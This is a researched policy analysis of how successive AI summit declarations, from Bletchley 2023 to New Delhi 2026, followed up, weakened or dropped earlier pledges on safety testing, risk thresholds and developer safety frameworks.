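# Accountability for earlier commitments in successive AI summit declarations

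## What are the AI summits, and what did each one promise?

The AI summits are international meetings on the governance of artificial intelligence. Heads of government and ministers attend them, along with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and the UK hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, France and India chaired the third in Paris in February 2025, and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will host another in 2028.

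At each summit, governments agreed to at least one declaration or statement, and in Seoul and New Delhi companies also signed their own commitments. These texts are the summits' outcome documents, and the states and organisations that put their names to them are the endorsers. Much of what they endorsed is principle, such as that AI should be human-centric and trustworthy. A smaller part consists of pledges, which are statements that the endorsers will do, or intend to do, something identifiable.

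### Hosts, agendas and three terms

The British government called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit and confined it largely to "frontier AI". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, defines the term as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with narrower systems that have comparably harmful capabilities. Because the definition is relative, a model that counted in 2023 may not count three years later, and a pledge about frontier AI covers whichever systems lead at the time.

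Two other terms recur in the pledges. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and researches their safety; the UK launched the first one at Bletchley. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it measures severe risks from its models and what it will do when a risk reaches a set threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly describes these frameworks as policies on how companies identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks.

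The host decides most of what happens at a summit. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, described how hosts had set the agenda and drawn up the guest list, with no settled procedure for choosing the next host. They observed that each summit's focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. The summits' names reflect this. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, read the change from "safety" to "action" as a turn towards AI adoption. India chose AI Impact Summit and arranged the programme around seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, energy efficiency and access to computing resources. Singh wrote in *For People, Planet, and Progress* that by the New Delhi summit the focus had moved decisively towards "diffusion, adoption,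 and development outcomes". Switzerland has picked "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for the Geneva summit.

A new host can change the subject this freely partly because the series has no permanent secretariat, a standing office that would handle administration between summits. The 2025 memo listed tracking commitments as one job a secretariat could do. Eighteen months later, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found in an update to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the summits still relied on informal structures and an ad hoc secretariat. No standing office therefore keeps a record of what earlier summits pledged.

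### What the documents are, and who endorsed them

None of the outcome documents is a treaty. The clearest evidence comes from the Council of the European Union, where member governments approve what the European Commission endorses on the Union's behalf. *End of Written Procedure* (2025) calls the Paris text an "NBI", or non-binding instrument, and *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) uses the full phrase for the New Delhi text. The wording of the summit documents also suggests that they are not binding. Countries at Bletchley "resolve" to support research, and ministers in Seoul "plan" to collaborate. The New Delhi text, published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

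The four summits produced nine main outcome documents.

| Date | Outcome document | Endorsers | Bletchley countries missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 | None |
| 2 November 2023 | Safety Testing: Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes | 10 countries, the EU and leading AI companies | 18, among them China and India |
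| 2 November 2023 | Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit | The UK alone, as chair | Not applicable |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, with its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent | 10 countries and the EU | The same 18 |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 AI developers, later 20 | Not applicable |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Brazil, China, Ireland |
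| 11 February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (Paris) | 57 countries and 15 organisations on the list of 11 February 2025 | Israel, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, UK, US |
| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 86 countries and 2 organisations on 21 February 2026; 91 countries and organisations on 24 February | Nigeria, Türkiye |
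| February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Frontier AI companies, including Indian firms | Not applicable |

China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations but neither of the government texts from Seoul. The Seoul leaders' declaration came from a small group that did not include China. The ministers' statement was open to more countries, but China did not sign it, although it took part in the meeting in person, according to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a UK government press release of 22 May 2024. A Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai, signed the companies' commitments the day before. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed everything at Bletchley and Seoul, declined the Paris statement, and endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

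Signatory counts for the last two summits vary by source and date. For Paris, The Brussels Times gave 58 countries in *Paris Summit* (2025). The list that the Élysée released with its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) also has 58 numbered entries, but Estonia appears twice, leaving 57 countries. For New Delhi, an Agence France-Presse report carried by Daily Sabah (2026) on 21 February gave 86 countries and two international organisations. Three days later, the Indian news agency IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the combined total to 91. The embassy's list has 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. It includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it probably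 dates from between the two reports.

The changing lists matter for accountability because a government can be expected to answer only for pledges it made. Eighteen countries and the EU appear on all four broad lists (Bletchley, the Seoul ministers, Paris and New Delhi), or nineteen countries if New Zealand's late accession to Bletchley counts. About sixty of the countries that endorsed New Delhi had never endorsed Bletchley.

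### The pledges

These documents contain seventeen pledges specific enough to check later. Each pledge's addressee is whoever was meant to receive or use the result, if the text names anyone.

| Pledge | Document | Maker | Addressee | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support an international network of research on frontier AI safety | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Policymakers and the public | None |
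| Build risk-based national policies, with tools for safety testing | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | None named | None |
| Share the results of model evaluations where safe | Safety Testing statement | 10 countries and the EU | Countries where the model will be in use | None |
| Build an evaluation process at the UK AI Safety Institute | Safety Testing statement | UK | None named | In time for the next generation of models, including those of 2024 |
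| Support independent testing of their next models | Chair's Summary | Companies at the session | Safety institutes | None |
| Support an independent "State of the Science" report | Chair's Summary | Countries at Bletchley | Governments | Before the Paris summit (a date set in Seoul) |
| Return to more ambitious safety policies | Chair's Summary | Participants at Bletchley | None named | The Seoul and Paris summits |
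| Develop a network for AI safety science and report progress | Seoul Statement of Intent | 10 countries and the EU | Unnamed "key partners" | None |
| Identify thresholds for severe risk (the threshold pledge) | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | None named | Proposals before the Paris summit |
| Share evaluation datasets and collaborate on testing guidelines | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | One another's institutes | None |
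| Publish a safety framework | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 developers | The public | The Paris summit |
| Withhold any model whose risks stay above the developer's thresholds | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 developers | None named | None |
| Support digital public goods through a Public Interest AI platform | Paris statement | 9 founding countries | Public and private AI projects | None |
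| Keep addressing AI risks to information integrity and continue work on transparency | Paris statement | Paris endorsers | None named | None |
| Initiate a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI | Paris statement | Paris endorsers | United Nations | None |
| Publish anonymised data on how people use AI | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Participating companies | Policymakers and researchers | The next summit |
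| Improve evaluations across languages and cultures | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Participating companies | None named | None |

The UK government published two versions of the plan to test models before release, both on the second day of the Bletchley summit. In the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognise an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations happen and plan to work together on methods, while the companies present accept a general responsibility for safety testing. The stronger version, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), states that countries and companies had agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release, and that the companies would support independent evaluation of their next models. Whether the testing pledge was kept depends on which version is used to judge it.

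According to the same summary, participants also agreed that the summits in Korea and France would return to several stronger policies they had suggested. One was a rule that developers must prove certain models safe before deploying them.

The Seoul summit produced the most precise texts. The Australian government's edition of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) brings the government documents together. In one of them, the Statement of Intent, the leaders say they intend to coordinate their work on AI safety science so as to "report progress", but they did not settle to whom or when. The developers' text is also voluntary, but it sets a date for a named product. AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, keeps a copy as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,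 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations had joined by 7 February 2025.

The Paris and New Delhi summits promised less. Only nine countries founded the Public Interest AI platform at Paris. Italy voted for the EU to endorse the Paris statement but had the Council record that Italy had too few details to decide whether to join the platform. The New Delhi Declaration adds no government pledges. Its endorsers "take note of" or "recognize" a series of voluntary charters, platforms and guidance notes, and they come closest to a promise when they look forward to turning their aspirations into "concrete actions". Agence France-Presse also found no concrete commitments in the declaration. The checkable promises at the New Delhi summit came from companies. Fortune, in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), reported that they undertook to publish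 aggregated data on real-world use, and The Asia Group, in *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability*, gave the deadline as the next AI summit, which is now the Geneva summit.

Only six of the seventeen pledges have a deadline, and five of those were due by the Paris summit. Even these vary in firmness. The developers promised to publish by then, but the ministers had only "the ambition" of developing threshold proposals, and they "look forward" to a scientific report that independent experts were writing. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration sets a date for anything its endorsers promised to do.

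### Why follow-up matters

The summit documents set no penalty for a government or company that lets a pledge lapse. At Bletchley, the chair recorded that "multiple participants" already wanted existing voluntary commitments put on a legal or regulatory footing in due course. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the State of the Science report, welcomed the developers' commitments in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government's press release from Seoul, but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. In the same release, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, said he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

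Without a legal sanction, that public judgement is the main pressure left. It works through reputation, because a minister or chief executive who expects a question about last year's promise has a reason to keep it, or at least to explain why they didn't. But somebody has to ask where the answer will attract attention, and the summits are an obvious place. Velasco and colleagues credited the summits' regular schedule with keeping participants accountable, and proposed interim meetings whose tasks would include tracking progress on earlier commitments. They also warned that too much formal structure could put off the governments whose goodwill keeps the series going. A review of past pledges needs little structure, though. The next host could include one in a paragraph of the next declaration if the other endorsers agreed to the wording.

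## How can one tell whether a declaration kept or dropped an earlier pledge?

The endorsers of a later declaration can report on an earlier pledge, renew it, mention it, repeat its substance without attribution, or leave it out. The table arranges these options as a scale, with phrases from the Australian government's edition of the Seoul texts and the Élysée's release of the Paris statement. A reader can place a pledge by starting at the top and stopping at the first rule that fits.

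| Step | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | The text identifies the pledge or its product and reports something done about it | Seoul ministers: "We note the publication of the independent interim International Scientific Report" |
| Reaffirmed | The text identifies the pledge and the endorsers promise it again, with no report on progress | Paris, on a UN pledge: "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate a Global Dialogue" |
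| Cited | The text names the pledge or its summit, with no report and no new promise | Paris: "we note the voluntary commitments launched there" |
| Echoed | The text repeats part of what the pledge was to do, without naming the source | Seoul ministers: "our increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" |
| Dropped | The text contains neither the pledge's name nor its substance | Paris has no counterpart to the Seoul ministers' plan "to identify thresholds" |

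The first example is a minimal review. By the time ministers met in Seoul, an interim version of the "State of the Science" report pledged at Bletchley had been published under a new title, and the ministers noted its publication. They didn't say which governments had helped or how, but they did show that the pledge had produced a result.

Echoes of an earlier pledge take more judgement to identify. In the Bletchley *Safety Testing* statement, published by the UK government, governments recognised their "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". The Seoul ministers' wording is similar enough that it fairly clearly comes from this statement, although it weakens "seeing that" tests happen to "promoting" them. A shared topic isn't enough to establish a link. The New Delhi Declaration briefly mentions "industry-led voluntary measures", which could mean the developers'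 Seoul commitments or any other corporate code, so it is a faint echo at most.

A declaration that mentions an earlier summit does not necessarily keep every pledge made there. The Paris text names the Seoul summit but does not specifically mention the ministers' plan on risk thresholds. Its phrase "voluntary commitments" fits what the developers signed, but the ministers never used the word "voluntary" for their own plan. The threshold pledge therefore counts as dropped at Paris, though a more generous reader could stretch the phrase to cover it.

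The scale measures how well a text keeps track of a pledge, not how much it advances the policy. An echo with a firm verb may advance the policy more than a citation that commits to little. But a reader checking what became of a pledge can trace a citation to its source, which is not possible with an echo.

### How much each verb promises

Whether a declaration reaffirmed an earlier pledge or only cited it depends on the verb, and several bodies have written down what diplomatic verbs mean. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"*, adopted on 7 September 2001, defines both as neutral terms that express "neither approval nor disapproval". The decision doesn't govern the AI summits, which are not UN meetings, but the governments that negotiate summit texts also negotiate UN texts.

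Other verbs can be roughly ranked by strength. IUCN Japan (2012), part of a conservation network, did this in a guide to the vocabulary of the UN biodiversity convention for Japanese readers. For responses to other people's work, it ranked "note" as the weakest verb, "welcome" as stronger and "endorse" as the strongest. For a body's response to its own work, the scale runs from "take note" up to "adopt".

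The most detailed list comes from the University of Toronto, home of the research groups that score whether G7 and G20 governments keep their summit promises. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sorts verbs by whether they create a political obligation:

- "Commit", "agree", "pledge" and "intend to" create one. The Seoul ministers' "plan to" is not on the list, but it is close to "intend to".
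- "Reaffirm" creates one if its object is a commitment. "Reaffirm the need for" does not.
- "Note", "welcome", "look forward to" and "recognize the importance" create none.
- "Commend" is missing from the list. It praises something already done, though, and the manual requires a commitment to concern future action.

The Global Governance Program codes even genuine reaffirmations as weak commitments, reasoning that they add nothing new and require no further action. It also lets context override its list of verbs. "Recall" normally creates no commitment, but the program's manual accepts the G8's 2011 statement "we recall our strong commitment" to Libya's sovereignty, because the leaders were reaffirming their support elsewhere at the time. The choice of verb does seem to matter for compliance. According to the manual, John Kirton and Jessica Rapson compared eight possible causes of compliance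 across more than 200 G20 commitments and found that the binding strength of the verb was the best predictor.

Paragraph 5 of the Paris statement cites earlier summit commitments but neither reviews nor renews them. Its endorsers "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and then write that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". They identify the earlier commitments, so they have not dropped or merely echoed them, but they do not say whether anyone kept them or promise to keep them now. Stronger wording was available to the drafters, since one paragraph earlier participants "reaffirmed their commitment" to a dialogue and a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly had already agreed.

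A fair objection to this reading is that developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and governments can't renew a promise that somebody else made. The governments at Paris could still have welcomed the commitments, urged the developers to keep them, or recorded how many companies had published the safety frameworks due by that summit. But the Paris wording was no weaker than Seoul's, since the Seoul leaders also used "note" for the commitments on the day the companies announced them.

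Pledges have to be placed on the scale from the documents themselves, because press reports tend to use stronger verbs. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) said that governments "reaffirmed their prior commitments" to cooperation on AI safety, but the leaders' declaration says only "Building on the work laid out" at Bletchley. The magazine's report on the second day, also headed *AI Seoul Summit*, said that more than two dozen countries had "committed" to developing shared risk thresholds, but the ministers had written only "plan to".

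### Counting keywords

Counting words is quicker than close reading. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, by the Indian technology-policy researcher Sunil Abraham, tabulates keyword frequencies for the four summits. "Safe" and "safety" fall from 82 at Bletchley to 38 at Seoul, 6 at Paris and 0 at New Delhi. "Risk" falls from 57 to 26, 1 and 0. Abraham links the Bletchley figures to the Bletchley Declaration, but they are far too high for that document.

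The counts below come from the Bletchley text published by the UK government, the Australian government's edition of the three Seoul texts, the Élysée's Paris statement, and the New Delhi Declaration as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade. They cover the body of each text, including section headings, but not titles or lists of endorsers. They also exclude related words such as "safeguard". "Open*" means any word that begins with "open".

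| Text | Safe, safety | Risk, risks | Open* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 15 | 18 | 1 |
| Seoul Declaration | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Seoul Statement of Intent (annex) | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Paris statement | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| New Delhi Declaration | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Abraham did not list the documents he counted, but they can largely be inferred from his figures. His Seoul figures for safety and risk exactly match the counts for the declaration and the ministers' statement without the annex. For Bletchley, he probably added two longer texts that the UK government published on the summit's second day, the chair's summary and the statement on safety testing. With those included, "safe" and "safety" occur about 75 times and "risk" about 55 times, and page titles and footnotes could explain most of the remaining difference from his figures. So the Bletchley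 column appears to include the host's summary of the discussions, while the other columns contain only texts that governments endorsed.

That difference accounts for most of the first drop. In the texts that countries endorsed, safety words rose from 15 at Bletchley to 38 at Seoul, or 53 with the annex. Their frequency also rose, from roughly 13 per thousand words in the Bletchley Declaration to roughly 17 in the two Seoul texts that Sunil Abraham counted. Abraham put the fall at Paris at 84.2%, but those two Seoul texts together are nearly three times as long as the Paris statement. Per thousand words, the count fell by a little over half, from about 17 to about 8.

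The figures for "open*" are worse. Abraham counted none in the New Delhi declaration, although it mentions "Open-source AI applications" and his own commentary describes its "explicit embrace of open AI resources". He counted 7 for Seoul and derived a ratio of 5.43 safety references to each reference to openness, but neither of the two texts behind his safety count contains a word that begins with "open". A search for "open*" also matches the company name OpenAI, which appears in the UK's summary of Bletchley.

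Even an accurate count of safety words doesn't show whether a declaration made a promise or only mentioned the topic. None of the six in the Paris statement is part of a renewed pledge. Two are in lists of adjectives such as "safe, secure and trustworthy", and one is in the name of the Bletchley summit. The others are in a reference to "questions of safety", the phrase "Trust and Safety", and praise for past cooperation on AI safety. Of the 26 in the Seoul ministers' statement, one is in the phrase "social safety nets".

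A keyword search can find no matches even when a declaration covers the topic in other words. The New Delhi endorsers wrote that understanding the "potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". A search for "safety" misses that line, but Agence France-Presse, in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, quoted it as the declaration's cautious treatment of AI safety risks.

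The counts do show the series' turn away from safety as its main theme, which Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also described. Searching for a pledge's own vocabulary is more useful for tracking that pledge. For example, "thresholds" appears twice in the Seoul ministers' statement but not in the Paris or New Delhi texts. Such a search narrows down what to read, although a later text could still describe the same idea in other words.

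### Three traps

A pledge can disappear from a later declaration without every endorser having abandoned a promise, because the endorsers change. Of the 57 countries that endorsed the Paris statement, only 21 had joined the Seoul ministers' threshold pledge nine months earlier. The other 36 had not made that pledge in their own names, though 22 of them are EU members and the EU had endorsed the Seoul text. Six countries that had made the pledge, including the United States and the United Kingdom, did not endorse the Paris statement, so its omission there is not evidence that they dropped it. Changed membership is a much weaker explanation for any omission at New Delhi, where 25 of the 27 countries behind the Seoul ministers' statement endorsed the declaration.

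Work on a pledge may also continue elsewhere even if the declarations don't mention it. Velasco and colleagues named the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI among the summit series' early achievements. The final version was due before the Paris summit, yet the Paris statement doesn't mention it. On the scale, the pledge to support the report counts as dropped at Paris, even though work on the report had not stopped.

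The last mistake is to read only the main declaration. The Seoul leaders acknowledged the Bletchley statement on safety testing by name, but in the annex. A reader who skipped the annex would find only the ministers' echo of it and place the testing plan one step too low. Companies' pledges are also easy to miss. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments came "in addition to the declaration", whose text does not include them. At Seoul, the leaders' declaration does not mention thresholds, but developers undertook to keep risks below "pre-defined thresholds", as quoted in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. All of a summit's outcome documents therefore need checking before a pledge counts as dropped. It also matters who made each promise, because a developer that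 sets thresholds for its own models has not carried out the ministers' plan to identify shared ones.

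## What did the Seoul and Paris documents say about earlier pledges?

At Seoul, governments returned to most of their Bletchley pledges, usually without naming Bletchley as the source. In Paris nine months later, they praised both summits in one sentence but left out almost all of the earlier pledges.

### Seoul on Bletchley

The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which the UK government published, covers Bletchley in half a sentence. The leaders say they are building on the work laid out there, then turn to the links between safety, innovation and inclusivity. They give more attention to a G7 text, the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, and undertake to "continue to focus on supporting the operationalisation" of it, but they make no comparable commitment for anything agreed at Bletchley.

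Ministers met the next day. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they "acknowledge the achievements initiated" at Bletchley but do not name any. Taken alone, the acknowledgement is a courtesy to the previous host, the UK, which also co-hosted the Seoul summit.

The ministers' only real review of an earlier pledge was to note that the interim scientific report had been published. They also resolved to work together on future reports, which goes beyond the original pledge. That pledge covered a single report, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). No other pledge is covered as fully in the Seoul or Paris documents.

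The leaders' annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), comes close to a second review. In it, leaders "commend the collective work to create or expand" public institutions for AI safety, including AI safety institutes. Some of the same governments had said at Bletchley that they planned to invest in public capacity for testing, so the statement reports some action on that plan. But the leaders didn't say how many institutes existed, which countries had them or whether any had tested a model.

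Elsewhere, the Seoul texts repeat the substance of the Bletchley Declaration without crediting it. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU "resolve to support an internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety. In the Seoul annex, ten of those countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The later wording softens "resolve" to "ambition" and drops "inclusive". The leaders did not explain whether they meant the Bletchley network or a separate one.

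Even the Seoul ministers' use of the word "reaffirm" added little accountability for earlier pledges. They reaffirmed developers' "particular responsibility" for the safety of their systems, which the Bletchley countries had called "particularly strong". That statement renewed a principle about companies and committed no government to anything. In their last paragraph, the ministers used the word again for a general intent to harness AI for good.

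There is one proper review of earlier pledges, at Seoul, and a partial review of the institutes. In fairness, the Bletchley pledges were less than seven months old at the time of Seoul, and many had produced few results. The later documents also clearly draw on the earlier texts, since they repeat much of their substance.

### What happened to the testing statement

The Bletchley document with the most operational detail was the chair's statement on safety testing, which the UK government issued after a smaller session. At that session, leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, to discuss testing the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society.

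Governments recognised that they had a role in external evaluations, which were to cover potentially harmful capabilities before and after deployment. They planned to share the results, exchange staff, and work towards common testing methods and eventually common standards. Almost every item carries a qualifier, such as "depending on their circumstances" or "where possible". Still, the UK government presented the agreement in its press release as a move away from leaving judgements about safety "solely with the companies".

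The ten countries and the EU that acknowledged the testing statement in the Seoul annex were the same ones that had agreed to it. But they did not report whether any test had taken place, whether anyone had shared a result, or whether the UK AI Safety Institute had its promised evaluation process ready.

The ministers kept only weaker versions of the earlier pledges. The plan to share test outcomes became the "sharing of information about models", one of several steps that cooperation "may include". They planned to share evaluation datasets, which are test materials rather than results. They extended the idea of external evaluations to a much larger group of 27 countries and the EU, but only for models that "could pose severe risks".

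The largest loss is that none of the three government texts from Seoul repeats that models should be tested before release. The annex instead describes safety work on "commercially and publicly available AI systems", which suggests systems already on the market. Timing was central at Bletchley because a test after release can't stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. The Seoul governments also never mentioned the chair's summary, which contained a stronger version of the plan.

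The Paris statement left out the testing plans. It does not contain the words "testing" or "evaluation", and the nearest term is "audit", listed among projects that a new Public Interest AI initiative might support. Eight of the ten countries behind the testing statement endorsed the Paris text, as did the EU. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, complained in *Leaked*, a Transformer article on a draft of the Paris text, that the draft offered nothing concrete on "government testing of AI systems".

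### Paris, paragraph by paragraph

The first two of the Paris statement's six numbered paragraphs do not mention any earlier AI summit. The first links the Paris summit to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and to the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, a development-finance initiative. The second describes an "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach".

The Paris statement cites earlier summits as a precedent in only a few places. One is a footnote to the title, in the version the Élysée released, which restricts the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul government texts contain no such written restriction, though their drafters may have taken it for granted.

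Paragraph 3 of the Paris statement sets out the summit's priorities and the work they rest on. The endorsers acknowledge "existing multilateral initiatives on AI" and list UN resolutions, the UN's Global Digital Compact, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the African Union's AI strategy, and work by the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. The list omits the Bletchley and Seoul summits, although it is open-ended because it begins with "including". The Seoul leaders had credited many of the same bodies, but they named Bletchley first, as the work they were building on.

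The same paragraph of the Paris statement also says that AI and energy were discussed "at a Summit for the first time and in a multi-stakeholder format". Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit had already encouraged companies to use low-power chips and run environmentally friendly data centres, and had praised the co-hosts' work on "sustainability and resilience". The Paris claim may hold for the format or depth of the discussion, but a drafter who was consulting the Seoul text would probably have mentioned what the ministers said there.

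The Paris statement's only reaffirmation is in paragraph 4, and it covers the dialogue and scientific panel agreed at the UN. Governments had already resolved at Bletchley "to sustain an inclusive global dialogue" on AI, but the Paris endorsers traced their dialogue only to the Global Digital Compact.

In paragraph 5, the endorsers praise the two summits and note the "voluntary commitments launched there". They call the summits "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" but give no example of that progress, although examples were available. CSIS recorded that the first full International AI Safety Report, the successor to the interim version noted at Seoul, came out a week before the Paris summit. The endorsers could have noted it in one clause, as ministers had done for the interim version.

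The paragraph ends with promises to "keep addressing" AI's risks to information integrity and to "continue the work" on transparency, which implies that this work had already begun. The Bletchley countries had worried about disinformation and encouraged developers to be transparent. Many other bodies had done the same, and the Paris endorsers did not say whose work they were continuing.

In paragraph 6 of the Paris statement, the endorsers look forward to four events outside the summit series where they can "follow up on our commitments": a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Thailand, the 2025 World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit. At Bletchley, governments had looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and the Seoul leaders had named the coming summit in France. The Paris text doesn't mention a next summit, although Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety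 and regulation concerns behind*, reported within two days that India would host it. The omission may reflect doubts about the series. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits, to concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies.

Paragraph 5 of the Paris text mentions the earlier commitments, so some critics overstated their absence. Transformer wrote in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* that Paris had ignored them "entirely", and the blogger Zvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, listed them among the things missing from the text. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a RUSI commentary by the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, more accurately describes "the most cursory allusion to the Bletchley aims".

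Writing in *Expert Comment* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green approved of the turn away from a safety rhetoric that they saw as focused on existential threats. They were arguing for new priorities, which is no reason to leave the old pledges unreported, and a government that had changed its mind about those pledges could have said so.

### The drafts

The public versions of the Paris text show that nobody removed a stronger reference to earlier pledges in the final days. Transformer published a draft dated 30 January 2025, twelve days before the summit closed, and its paragraph on Bletchley and Seoul matches the final one word for word. So does the paragraph in the version of the Élysée statement that the Council of the EU's secretariat circulated on 7 February.

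One sentence in paragraph 4 did change. In the draft of 30 January, the endorsers "take notes of efforts and discussions" in forums that deal with AI governance. In the Council's version, they "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The final statement returns to the January wording. The Council of the EU recorded that EU governments had finished voting on 6 February, so the Commission apparently endorsed a text in Paris that differed by one sentence from the one they had approved.

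*Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, described a working group that the two had co-chaired for India and France, made up of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The group spent seven months on a "cartography" of AI governance that included safety frameworks. Such a map could have shown where the Seoul pledges stood, and the endorsers' sentence about it would have been a natural place to report this. But the drafted sentence never mentioned earlier pledges, so removing it did not remove any reference to them.

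Text may still have been cut before 30 January. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025), a note dated 4 February, shows that the Commission had presented drafts to member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and invited written comments. The note opens by saying that the Paris summit "follows from" Bletchley and Seoul, which states the link more plainly than anything in the statement. EU governments therefore had at least one chance to ask for more than paragraph 5 after it had taken its final form, but any such request had no effect.

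### Why the UK and the US did not sign

The UK did not cite neglect of the Bletchley and Seoul pledges as a reason for refusing to sign the Paris declaration, though it had more reason than most to do so, having hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street also said the declaration did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", and denied that it was following Washington.

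Twycross (2025), a minister replying in July to a question from the House of Lords, repeated the two objections almost verbatim. She added that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. She did not mention Bletchley or Seoul in her letter.

The British government's phrase "harder questions around national security" may have referred partly to the lost testing plans, since national security risks were the first item on the Bletchley testing agenda. But no British official quoted in these accounts made that connection, and one private remark is evidence against it. *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a Financial Times report, says that a person close to the government suggested the wording was "too restrictive". That complaint is odd, because the government was publicly criticising the text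 for being vague.

American reasons are known mainly through the press, and the reports differ:

- *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a report in The Times, said that the Trump administration opposed the language on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and had pushed for its removal.
- The Financial Times quoted an official from a signatory country who was present for the talks and said that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off.
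- Ó hÉigeartaigh cited an earlier Times report that the US had stipulated no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN.

The final statement mentions the UN several times and has a passage on AI's energy use, so the French organisers did not meet those two conditions. It does not mention existential risk, but neither did the draft of 30 January, and the omission suited the hosts. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed such risks as "science fiction". American pressure may have kept the subject out, but the drafts contain no sign that the organisers removed anything because of it.

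A condition against mentioning existential risk would have made some Seoul pledges awkward to renew, especially the plan on thresholds for severe risk. The reported conditions come no closer than this to addressing earlier pledges. In his speech, Vice President JD Vance mentioned the first summit only to say that he had not come to discuss AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) reports that the Biden administration had contributed to the drafting, so the change of president cannot explain everything about the text.

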